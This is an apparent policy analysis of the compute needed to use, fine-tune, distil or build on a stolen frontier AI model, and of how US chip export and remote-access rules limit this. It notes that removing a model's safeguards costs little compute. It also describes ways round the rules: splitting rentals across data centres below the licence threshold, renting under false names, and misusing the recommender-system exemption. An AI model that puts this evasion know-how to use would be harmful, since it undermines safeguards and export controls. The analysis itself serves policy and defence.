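An attacker who wanted to break into 10,000 networks would need 560,000 chip-hours, at AISI's median of 56 per network. Sixty-four H100s could supply that in a year. To attack all 10,000 in the same 15 hours, the attacker would need about 36,000 H100s, or 4,000 to 8,000 if each attack took only as much computing as a fast agent running on Kimi K3. A shortage of chips might therefore prevent a sudden attack on a whole country, but it would do much less to prevent a long campaign of spying or extortion.

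Many large attacks would not need a separate effort for each victim. Once a model has found a flaw in a popular browser, ordinary software can exploit that flaw against any number of people without further inference. An attacker could also prepare over several months and then attack every target on the same day. Multiplying the compute needed for one intrusion by the number of victims therefore gives an upper limit for this kind of attack.

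Suppose a state uses a model for mass surveillance of a billion people, each of whom writes 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) a day, and the model reads all of it once. DeepSeek's figures for its own servers, adjusted for new text and for Kimi K3's size, suggest that one H100 could read about 1,400 tokens a second, so the state would need about 16,000 H100s. If the model also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each person a day, it would need another 30,000. Most of the computing would then be used for reasoning, as in Ord's scenario.

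Surveillance agencies would probably find ways to use fewer chips. DeepSeek's V4-Flash has an eighth of K3's active parameters, so an agency might need only about 2,000 chips to read every message with it, and could save the frontier model for suspicious messages. But recorded phone calls and video would add a lot of material. A country of 25 million people would need only a fortieth as many chips as one of a billion, or 400 to 1,150 for the full frontier model. Open-weight models are probably good enough for most of this work, so to limit surveillance, controls would have to work whether or not anyone had stolen a model.

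Running a national economy on a stolen model would take far more chips. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, October 2026) estimates that the AI hardware produced worldwide over the following two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models. Stewart puts the upper limit at nearly two billion with cheap models. About 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues, compared with 72% in the United States. If China also gets a tenth of the new hardware, it could run between a million and a few tens of millions of agents on the best models, compared with its workforce of more than 700 million people.

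American companies can't get all the capacity they want either. Epoch AI's estimates in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* show that the world's capacity to run agents grew much faster than its raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. Yet Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Ord's argument fits the case of a Chinese company that put a stolen model into service. The company would have to take chips away from models China already had. It would gain whatever advantage the stolen model had over those, but it could not serve many more customers.

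### A staff of AI researchers

OpenAI's use of its own models gives some idea of how much computing a state would need to speed up its AI research with a stolen model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At $3 per chip-hour, that would buy 800 chip-hours, or about 33 H100s running day and night. On these assumptions, a state would need about 33,000 H100s to give a thousand researchers the same help.

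The median doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users consume. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day, equivalent to about 320 H100s each. In a September post, OpenAI had put the median for mid-August at just over $600 and the 90th percentile at more than $7,000. With such a wide spread, the average must be well above the median, so the total for a thousand researchers could be much more than 33,000 H100s. On the other hand, list prices include profit, so each dollar buys less computing than the calculation assumes.

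Counting agents instead of dollars gives a much lower estimate. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that OpenAI's research teams got 3.1 workdays from agents for every human workday in mid-August. The median researcher's spending had quadrupled by the November report, which fits Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. If the agents' working time also quadrupled, each researcher had about 12 agents working an eight-hour day, or the equivalent of four working around the clock. Four fast agents on Kimi K3 need about 2 or 3 H100-equivalents, so a thousand researchers would need 2,000 to 3,000.

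The two estimates differ by a factor of more than ten. This may be because OpenAI's models are much larger than Kimi K3, OpenAI's prices are well above its costs, or an agent's workday involves more computing than one continuous session. A reasonable range for a thousand researchers is 2,000 to 33,000 H100s, though the upper end could be too low if the heaviest users account for most of the spending.

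China could probably find that many chips for a government priority, but a smaller state would struggle to. The experiments could easily take more computing than the agents. The amount needed is also rising quickly. If use at OpenAI doubled every month for another four months, each researcher would need sixteen times as much. That rate can't last long, but a thief trying to keep up with a leading developer would need more and more chips, as Kidd's argument about states implies. A thief with a fifth as many chips as the model's owner would probably still do research faster than before the theft, but would find it hard to overtake the owner.

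### Who would run short

The table assumes a stolen model the size of Kimi K3. A small group is a criminal gang or terrorist organisation with tens of thousands of dollars to spend and no chips of its own. A small state has hundreds of H100s, or perhaps a few thousand. The last row assumes one agent per worker, running at anywhere from the slow rate to the fast rate.

| Use | H100s or equivalent | Would a shortage stop a small group? | A small state? | China? |
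|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a weapon | 24 for up to about a day | Only if it cannot rent or hijack chips | No | No |
| Breaking into one network | 24 for under a day, or ten days if one attempt in a hundred works | Only if it cannot rent or hijack chips | No | No |
| Breaking into 10,000 networks over a year | about 64 | Probably | No | No |
| Breaking into 10,000 networks at once | 4,000–36,000 | Yes | Probably | No |
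| Reading a whole population's messages | 16,000–46,000 for a billion people, 400–1,150 for 25 million | Not applicable | Perhaps | No |
| Agents for a thousand AI researchers | 2,000–33,000, plus chips for experiments | Yes | Probably | No, but it could slow the work |
| Agents for 100 million workers | 5.5 million–80 million | Yes | Yes, even for a smaller workforce | Yes |

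## How much compute does it take to retrain or build on a stolen model?

Besides running a stolen model, a thief may want to modify it or use it to build another. Removing the stolen model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, while developing a better successor may take many times as much.

The estimates below assume a model the size of Kimi K3 that took 10^26 operations to train. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and training uses perhaps 40% of that capacity. The original training would have taken about 70 million H100-hours (32,000 H100s for three months) and cost $210 million at $3 per H100-hour.

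Training on one token costs about six operations per active parameter, three times as much as reading or writing it, because the chips also have to work out how to adjust the weights. With K3's 104 billion active parameters, this gives

6 × 104 billion = 624 billion operations per token.

| Use of the stolen model | H100-hours | Share of original training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning, including removal of safeguards | Up to a few thousand | Under 0.01% |
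| Distilling skills into an existing small model | About 3,500 | About 0.005% |
| Training a new small model with the stolen one as teacher | About 2 million | About 3% |
| Continued pre-training on 1–10 trillion tokens | 430,000–4.3 million | 0.6–6% |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning | 400,000–80 million | 0.5% to slightly over 100% |
| A successor, including experiments | Hundreds of millions to 1.5 billion | Several times to about 20 times |

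These shares are order-of-magnitude estimates. If the original training took only a fifth as much compute, every share except the last would be five times larger.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little compute because it uses little text. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples. Training a K3-sized model on that many tokens would take about 2,800 H100-hours and cost about $8,000. Removing safeguards takes less compute than most fine-tuning, so a chip shortage would hardly hinder anyone who already had enough chips to run the model.

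For bigger changes, memory can be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Adjusting every weight requires storing each parameter, a correction for it, and a record of earlier corrections. That typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 45 terabytes for a model of K3's size, which would fill the memory of 560 H100s. Lighter kinds of fine-tuning need far less. A criminal gang could therefore modify a stolen model but would struggle to retrain it thoroughly.

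### Distillation with the weights in hand

DeepSeek distilled R1 (the teacher) into smaller existing open models (the students) using only about 4 billion tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A K3-sized teacher would need about 3,000 H100-hours to generate that many tokens, and training a 32-billion-parameter student on them would take about 500 more.

A student model trained on a larger model's outputs loses some of the larger model's ability, and smaller students lose more. On AIME, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8%, its 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%, and its 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

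A thief with the weights can get more training information from each token than a paying customer can. For each token it generates, a model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. A public service usually returns only the chosen token. If the text so far is "The largest city in Australia is", the customer sees "Sydney", while the thief might see 80% for Sydney, 15% for Melbourne and almost nothing for most other words. The thief can then train the student to match all of these probabilities, which is what "distillation" originally meant. This works most easily when the teacher and student divide text into the same tokens, which a thief can arrange for a new student but not always for an existing one.

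A thief who has the weights also avoids the defences that developers put around their services. CNAS notes that many American developers hide their models' reasoning because it makes good training material. A thief running the model can read all of it. They can also ask as many questions as their chips allow, and the developer has no account to ban.

A thief could use the stolen model's full probabilities to train a small new model from scratch. Suppose the new model has 13 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek's V4-Flash, and trains on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text, with the stolen model supplying its probabilities for each token. Running the stolen model would take about 2.1 × 10^24 operations and training the new one 0.8 × 10^24, for a total of about 3% of the stolen model's original training compute. Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models in a similar way, alongside a much larger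 model. Epoch AI thinks outsiders would find this much harder to do through a public service.

CNAS cites an estimate that the three Chinese companies Anthropic accused of distilling Claude collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. A thief would need roughly 50 to 140 H100s for three months to generate that many tokens with a stolen K3-sized model. A large company could easily spare that many chips, so chip controls would do little to stop this kind of distillation.

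### Adding knowledge and skills

Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. A thief can resume it with new material, such as recent scientific papers or a military's internal documents. Training on one trillion tokens, the equivalent of several million books, would take about 430,000 H100-hours, or about a month on 560 H100s, enough to hold the job in memory. The thief might then have to repeat some of the later training, because a finished model can lose some of its skill at following instructions when it goes back to predicting raw text.

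In reinforcement learning, a model tries each problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. This can make a model much more capable without any more pre-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were nearly identical at predicting text after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

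Inference can take up most of the chip time in reinforcement learning. Suppose a thief gives the stolen model 100,000 problems, with 64 attempts at each and 50,000 tokens per attempt. Generating those 320 billion tokens takes about 250,000 H100-hours, and training on them takes another 140,000. The total is about 0.5% of the compute used to train the original model. Attempts at hard agent tasks can run to 10 million tokens each, and at that length the same programme would take slightly more compute than the original training.

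Chips that are slow at arithmetic but have fast memory are more useful for training than they used to be. IFP made this point about the H20, which developers can use to generate attempts for reinforcement learning and to write synthetic training data. A thief could use H20s for that work and keep faster chips for adjusting the weights. But the stolen model already has the skills its developer taught it through reinforcement learning, so the thief needs training compute only for additional skills.

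### Building the next model

A successor that beats the stolen model will probably need a final training run at least as large as the original, unless the thief has better algorithms. Before that run, developers test many ideas about data, design and training methods, and these experiments take most of the compute. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025. That is about twenty times the cost of the training run assumed here, although the spending covered several models. At $3 per GPU-hour, $4.1 billion would rent about 156,000 H100s for a year.

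Epoch AI examined whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Smaller developers can try to invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each of these can close the gap only if it helps smaller developers much more than larger ones.

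Epoch AI doubts that the first two do. The larger companies also have talented researchers, and they can run more experiments. Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months. But large companies can also copy small ones. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

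Distillation helps smaller companies most, because they have a better model to learn from. Epoch AI suggests that it may reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is limited, and one of the better examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of the reason. Epoch AI adds that distillation probably can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning.

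Someone who steals the weights doesn't face that limit, because they get the full-sized model, including the results of its reinforcement learning, whether or not the developer has released it. Theft closes a tenfold compute gap for that one model, but the gap remains for the next model, and the thief still has to pay for the experiments. The owner's budget also keeps growing. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

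A simple formula gives a rough sense of what a shortage does to research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labour here includes AI researchers as well as human ones. If a thief had as much research labour as the owner but a tenth of the compute for experiments, the owner would progress about 2.8 times as fast (10^0.45). If a chip shortage also limited the number of AI researchers the thief could run, leaving it with a tenth of the labour, the owner would progress ten times as fast. The exponents are guesses, but the formula rightly assumes that extra researchers help less and less when they cannot test their ideas.

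### Can a stolen model make up for missing chips?

A thief short of chips could use the stolen model to choose experiments more carefully. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much difference this makes, using eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments on a single H100. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same conditions.

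Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If it needed 10 chip-hours to reach a given score, the best human attempts would have needed about 23. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

If a thief's own models trail by half a year, that trend implies that the stolen model would be about four times as efficient as the thief's best model. The gain would be smaller for a company with excellent human researchers, because they would outperform its older model. If experimental compute went 2.3 to 4 times as far, research would progress about 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast under Tadepalli's formula, a large benefit for no extra chips. But the owner has the same model, and might have one twice as efficient within three months.

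The thief could also use more inference on each decision. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, which raised its efficiency by an estimated 38% and its total cost by 53%. The efficiency gain is uncertain because the confidence interval includes no improvement. This tradeoff might still suit a thief with many H20s but few good training chips.

Frontier research is much messier than these tests, in which scoring usually took under ten minutes and the model had a clear measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that measure on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the human level to 0.54 times, although with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant. Their efficiency figure also measures time on one chip. A researcher who is twice as efficient finishes in half the time, but can't necessarily do the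 same work in the same time with half as many chips.

There is also less evidence that the models have better ideas. The quality of their final results, regardless of compute used, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in 540 final submissions, though they found none in the human submissions either. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with work that scientists later published. The models were good at picking broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches.

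Small experiments can also miss the most valuable improvements. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that some methods help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In a hypothetical example, a sparse design improves efficiency by 10% at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. A thief limited to small runs might reject such a method, and would gain less from stealing it.

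### How quickly the saving shrinks

As Ord pointed out, the saving from stealing a particular model shrinks as training gets cheaper. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $210 million in compute to train could be matched for about $86 million after six months, $35 million after a year and $6 million after two. CNAS had earlier projected that the cost would fall a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware.

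Anthropic's figures fit this pattern. According to Kaplan, algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent progress, and even some of the 2026 models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 operations, the threshold above which the rescinded US rule controlled closed weights. backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models took considerably less, and argued that this was bad news for controls based on compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models may not include the largest. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that algorithms developed since then would let a developer match it with 10^26.

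As algorithms improve, training a model of a given capability takes less compute. This makes theft less valuable, because a rival can soon train an equally good model, but it also makes chip controls less effective at stopping that rival. The compute requirement falls more slowly for outsiders than for the leading companies, since outsiders first have to discover or copy the better algorithms. A thief without those algorithms would have to steal each new generation of models to keep up with the frontier.

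Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers have used efficiency gains to build better models while also spending more, so a thief who can afford to match last year's best model is still a year behind.

### Do chip controls encourage theft?

Chip controls may give developers more reason to steal models, because a company short of compute gains most from skipping training. CNAS describes industrial espionage, distillation, chip smuggling and chip rental as ways China has tried to overcome the controls. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that each restriction on chips has led to a new workaround, and that distillation undermines the purpose of the controls.

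Suppose one developer has 80,000 H100s and another has 10,000. The training run assumed here would use 8,000 H100s for a year. If each developer trains its own model, the larger one has 72,000 H100s left to run it and the smaller one has 2,000. If they steal the model instead, they can use all their chips to run it. Theft therefore gives the larger developer 11% more compute to run the model and the smaller one five times as much.

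But the smaller developer still has only 10,000 H100s, enough to run about 180,000 slow agents on a K3-sized model, while the larger one could run about 1.45 million. A control that reduced a thief's stock from 80,000 chips to 10,000 would increase the temptation to steal, but it would also cut the amount of service or research the thief could run on the stolen model by seven-eighths.

Whether a chip shortage does more to motivate theft or to limit the use of a stolen model depends on the thief's purpose. A few dozen chips are enough for hacking or advice on weapons, so a shortage could add to the motive without limiting the harm. For a mass-market service or a race to build the next model, the number of chips limits the thief throughout, so the controls are more likely to help than to backfire, even if they make an attempted theft more likely.

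Developers and states would still be tempted to steal models without export controls. Developing a frontier model, including the compute for experiments, could occupy all of the larger developer's chips for a year or two, so that developer would also save a great deal of compute by stealing one. A state that wanted an unreleased model for its hacking abilities would have a reason to steal it however many chips the state had. The known distillation campaigns don't show how much the controls add to the temptation, because the Chinese companies were already short of chips when those campaigns took place.

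Tighter controls would barely change the motive of a small state with a few hundred H100s to steal a frontier model. It could not train one even under the present rules, so it can only steal one or use available open-weight models.

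## What do US rules on chips and rented computing now restrict?

The United States restricts AI chips mainly by requiring licences. A company sending an advanced chip to China, or to a Chinese company anywhere else, must apply for one from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have also needed a licence for chips going to a foreign data centre that will rent out a large amount of computing to Chinese customers. The rules are meant mainly to slow China's own AI development, so any effect on the use of stolen models is largely a by-product.

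The controls also apply outside the United States. Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on American designs, software or manufacturing equipment, so the US government claims authority over them even when a factory in Taiwan makes them and one foreign company sells them to another.

### The rules up to 2025

The first broad controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and items for supercomputers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip needed a licence if it combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections.

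In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of connection speed and relied on total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For an H100 at eight-bit precision, that gives

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The multiplication makes speeds at different precisions comparable, so a chip that does half as many operations on numbers twice as long has the same TPP. The 2023 rule controlled data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,400. But TPP doesn't account for memory, so a chip with 15% of the H100's TPP can run a model for a few people as well as the H100 can.

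Rented computing stayed outside the controls. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export regulations, and took the same position in 2014. A foreign customer who uses a chip remotely receives neither the chip nor the software on it, so BIS did not consider this an export. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in another country.

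In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set out a much more ambitious system of controls. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies, and it added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Chip companies and several friendly governments objected. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left it in the regulations for another eighteen months, so exporters could not be sure which parts of the older rules still applied.

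### H200s for China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its policy on chip exports to China. It had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence for a chip as good as Nvidia's H200. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers each application on its merits if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, with the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's B300 exceeds both limits, so BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence.

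The seller must meet many conditions. It must show that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must not be a military or intelligence user, and must have procedures to keep such users from accessing the chips remotely. The seller must also give BIS a list of expected remote customers from eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

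The rules also limit volume. For each type of chip, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total shipped to US customers since the chip first went on sale. If US customers had bought a million H200s, China could receive 500,000. At the rates estimated for H100s, those could run about nine million slow agents on a stolen model the size of Kimi K3. The cap therefore keeps China behind the United States in H200s but still allows far more chips than a state thief would need to use a stolen model easily.

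The checks on customers are more relevant to theft, but they have a gap. If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may pass on "model weights trained on" them to anyone the seller has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees. A stolen American model was trained on its developer's chips, so this condition would not obviously apply until the thief retrained the model on the rented chips. The ban on military users would apply whichever model they ran, but BIS would depend on a Chinese data centre to enforce it against China's own government.

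### Chinese companies outside China

Since November 2023, BIS has also required a licence to sell chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. The requirement depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. After the government stopped enforcing that rule, some exporters asked whether the requirement had lapsed.

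The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered on 31 May 2026 that it had not. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) describes this as a clarification of existing law. The January policy on H200s does not help these subsidiaries, because BIS still refuses licences by default for Chinese companies' operations abroad. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

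The guidance also let legitimate data-centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice. A subsidiary that had bought thousands of chips during the months of confusion could therefore keep running them. Under the guidance, it would still have those chips if its parent company or the Chinese government obtained stolen weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been slower to extend its blacklist of named companies to their affiliates. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed that change until 10 January 2027. The delay matters less for AI chips because the headquarters test already covers the subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It could still matter if a blacklisted company has an affiliate whose ultimate parent is based elsewhere.

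### Rented chips

The November 2026 rule followed a scandal over Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company suspected of sending chips to China (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule refers to ordinary AI as "super intelligence", or "SI", throughout because an executive order replaced the older term.

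The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies the new licence requirement to the chips, not to the rental contract. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on outside the United States, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume of computing power" to certain customers. These customers are entities that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than twenty countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

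The chip supplier therefore has to find out who its customer's customers are. If a data centre takes on Chinese clients only after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs the licence instead. The rule also covers indirect access, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by having a Singaporean middleman sign the contract. BIS will decide applications case by case, without a presumption of refusal.

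Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the threshold for a significant volume at a total TPP of more than 12,000,000. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a set of "linked" ones that share resources and balance work as one system. Morrison Foerster describes the total as computing provided to "companies" from the listed countries, which suggests that a data centre must add up the computing it provides to all its Chinese customers. Wiley's summary refers to "an entity", which could mean that each customer has its own allowance. Two Chinese customers with 500 H100s each would put a data centre over the threshold only if their computing is counted together.

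Under US export regulations, someone "knows" a fact if they are aware that it is very probably true, and deliberately avoiding finding out is no excuse. BIS also expects suppliers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. A data centre that ignored an obvious Chinese parent company would break the rule, but one that made an honest effort and was fooled by false papers probably would not. Someone using stolen weights has a strong reason to supply false papers, so the rule would work best against a Chinese company that rents computing openly for ordinary business.

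**Recommender systems.** The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show each user. BIS considers them less dangerous than other uses of AI. But they can run on the same chips as language models, and a large social media company may need thousands of those chips. Such a company could use some of them to run a stolen model at night, when fewer people are online. The exemption would then no longer apply, but the switch could go unnoticed because a data centre that rents out whole servers does not normally see what its customers run.

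A data centre that was already providing a significant volume of computing to Chinese customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it carries on without one, it will "face future export restrictions", which threaten its next delivery of chips but do not directly shut down the ones it has. This would give an operator planning to expand good reason to comply, but would matter less to one that already had all the chips it wanted.

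Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will send them on to a forbidden buyer. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian company would have to wait for. The American company still needs a licence if it plans to rent more than the threshold amount of computing to Chinese customers.

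This exception seems reasonable if the main worry is that chips will disappear from a warehouse, because BIS can inspect and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. It does less about rental, because someone who wants 24 H100s for a stolen model can rent them from an American cloud company under a false name. A large company with many small customers may be less likely to notice this than a small one.

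The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad. Factories must presume that an advanced chip of a certain complexity is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has removed some of the ways they could show this. That could limit the supply of non-American chips to China, though it would not affect chips made in Chinese factories.

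The table shows where this leaves a company with its headquarters in China.

| Way of getting chips | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Buying H200s for use in China | Yes, decided case by case |
| Buying B300s for use in China | Yes, with a presumption of refusal |
| Buying H200s or B300s for a subsidiary abroad | Yes, with a presumption of refusal |
| Renting up to 12,000,000 TPP at a foreign data centre | No |
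| Renting more than that | Yes, decided case by case |
| Renting any amount for a commercial recommender system | No |
| Renting chips inside the United States | Generally no |

The last row follows because the rule covers only chips that someone exports or moves between foreign owners, not a chip in Virginia that has never left the country. Separate sanctions already stop American companies from serving most customers in North Korea or Iran, but no such general ban covers China.

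### What fits below the threshold

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is easier to picture as a number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758.

A foreign data centre could therefore rent 757 H100s, enough to fill 94 eight-chip servers, to a Chinese customer without a licence. At $3 per chip-hour, they would cost about $55,000 a day.

A thief with 757 H100s could run about 31 copies of a stolen model the size of Kimi K3, since each copy needs about 24 H100s to serve a few users. The next table uses the same estimates of computing needs as before, and each row assumes that the thief uses all 757 chips for one purpose.

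| Use of 757 H100s | How much they could do |
|---|---|
| Separate copies of the model, each for a few users | 31 |
| Slow agents (about 20 tokens a second each) | About 14,000 |
| Fast agents (about 100 tokens a second each) | About 950–1,900 |
| Agents for AI researchers, at OpenAI's rate of use | Enough for about 20–380 researchers |
| Network intrusions like those in AISI's test | About 118,000 a year |
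| Further training on a trillion tokens | About 24 days |
| Repeating the model's original training | More than 10 years |

The threshold makes sense as a limit on training, because a company with 757 H100s could not train a frontier model in a useful time. BIS also says the rule will prevent the use of chips at a level of computing power that can run advanced models, but the threshold is far too high for that. A hacking team, a weapons programme or a small research group could do its work with a stolen model on a fraction of the permitted computing power. Even the lower limit for researchers allows enough chips to support a small laboratory.

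BIS would have to lower the threshold to under 380,000 TPP, about 3% of the present level, to prevent a data centre from renting out enough H100s to run a single copy of the model. Suppliers would then have to investigate far more customers, many of them ordinary companies running open-weight models. A lower threshold would still not stop someone willing to run the model slowly from a server's main memory.

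The number of copies that fit below the threshold depends on the chip, because TPP measures arithmetic speed but not memory. The H200 has more memory, so each copy of the model needs two servers instead of three, and 47 copies would fit. For the B300, the limit is about 300 chips based on its eight-bit speed, which is enough for 37 copies. Its TPP is higher at four-bit precision, which lowers the limit to nearer 200 chips, or 25 copies.

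H20s would provide the most capacity to run a model within the allowance. About 5,070 of them have a combined TPP of 12,000,000. Even if each produced only a quarter to two-fifths as much text as an H100, together they could produce roughly 1.7 to 2.7 times as much as 757 H100s. They could also hold about 210 copies of the model. But the H20's TPP is so low that the November rule may not cover it. A threshold that also counted memory would better reflect how well a group of chips can run a stolen model. BIS already uses memory bandwidth in its policy on H200s, so it would not need to invent a new measure.

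The allowance also applies separately to each data centre, or each linked set. Training a large model across unconnected sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but copies of a finished model can run independently. A thief could put one copy in each of twenty unconnected data centres, rent 757 H100s at each, and run about 275,000 slow agents without any site exceeding the threshold. Using more suppliers would increase the chance that somebody becomes suspicious, and the thief would have to move several terabytes of weights to each site. Still, for work that can be divided among many copies, the threshold limits the size of each rental more than the total amount of computing rented.

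### The customer's headquarters

Apart from the exemption for recommender systems, the November rule depends on who the customer is, not what it runs. If a Chinese university rents 2,000 H100s to study the climate, the data centre housing them could fall under the licence requirement. A Brazilian company with no Chinese owner could rent the same number in Europe to run stolen weights without the supplier needing a licence under this part of the rule.

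This approach is practical because a supplier can look up a company's owners before it ships anything, whereas it can't know what software a customer will load a year later. The data centre would also find it hard to check for stolen weights, because a thief can encrypt the files and rename the model. Someone would have to inspect the customer's machines or compare the model's answers with those of the original, and many legitimate customers would object.

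The headquarters test probably covers the most important cases for China, since the organisations able to use a stolen model at scale are mostly Chinese companies and state agencies. It should also cover an openly North Korean or Iranian customer, but in practice such a customer would use an intermediary and want too few chips to reach the threshold. The test is least useful against criminals, because a gang with members in four countries has no headquarters in the ordinary sense and can rent 24 chips through a company registered almost anywhere.

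### The end of the control on weights

The November rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, the export control classification number that the earlier rule had created for advanced closed model weights. Morrison Foerster lists the removal of 4E091 among the November rule's main changes.

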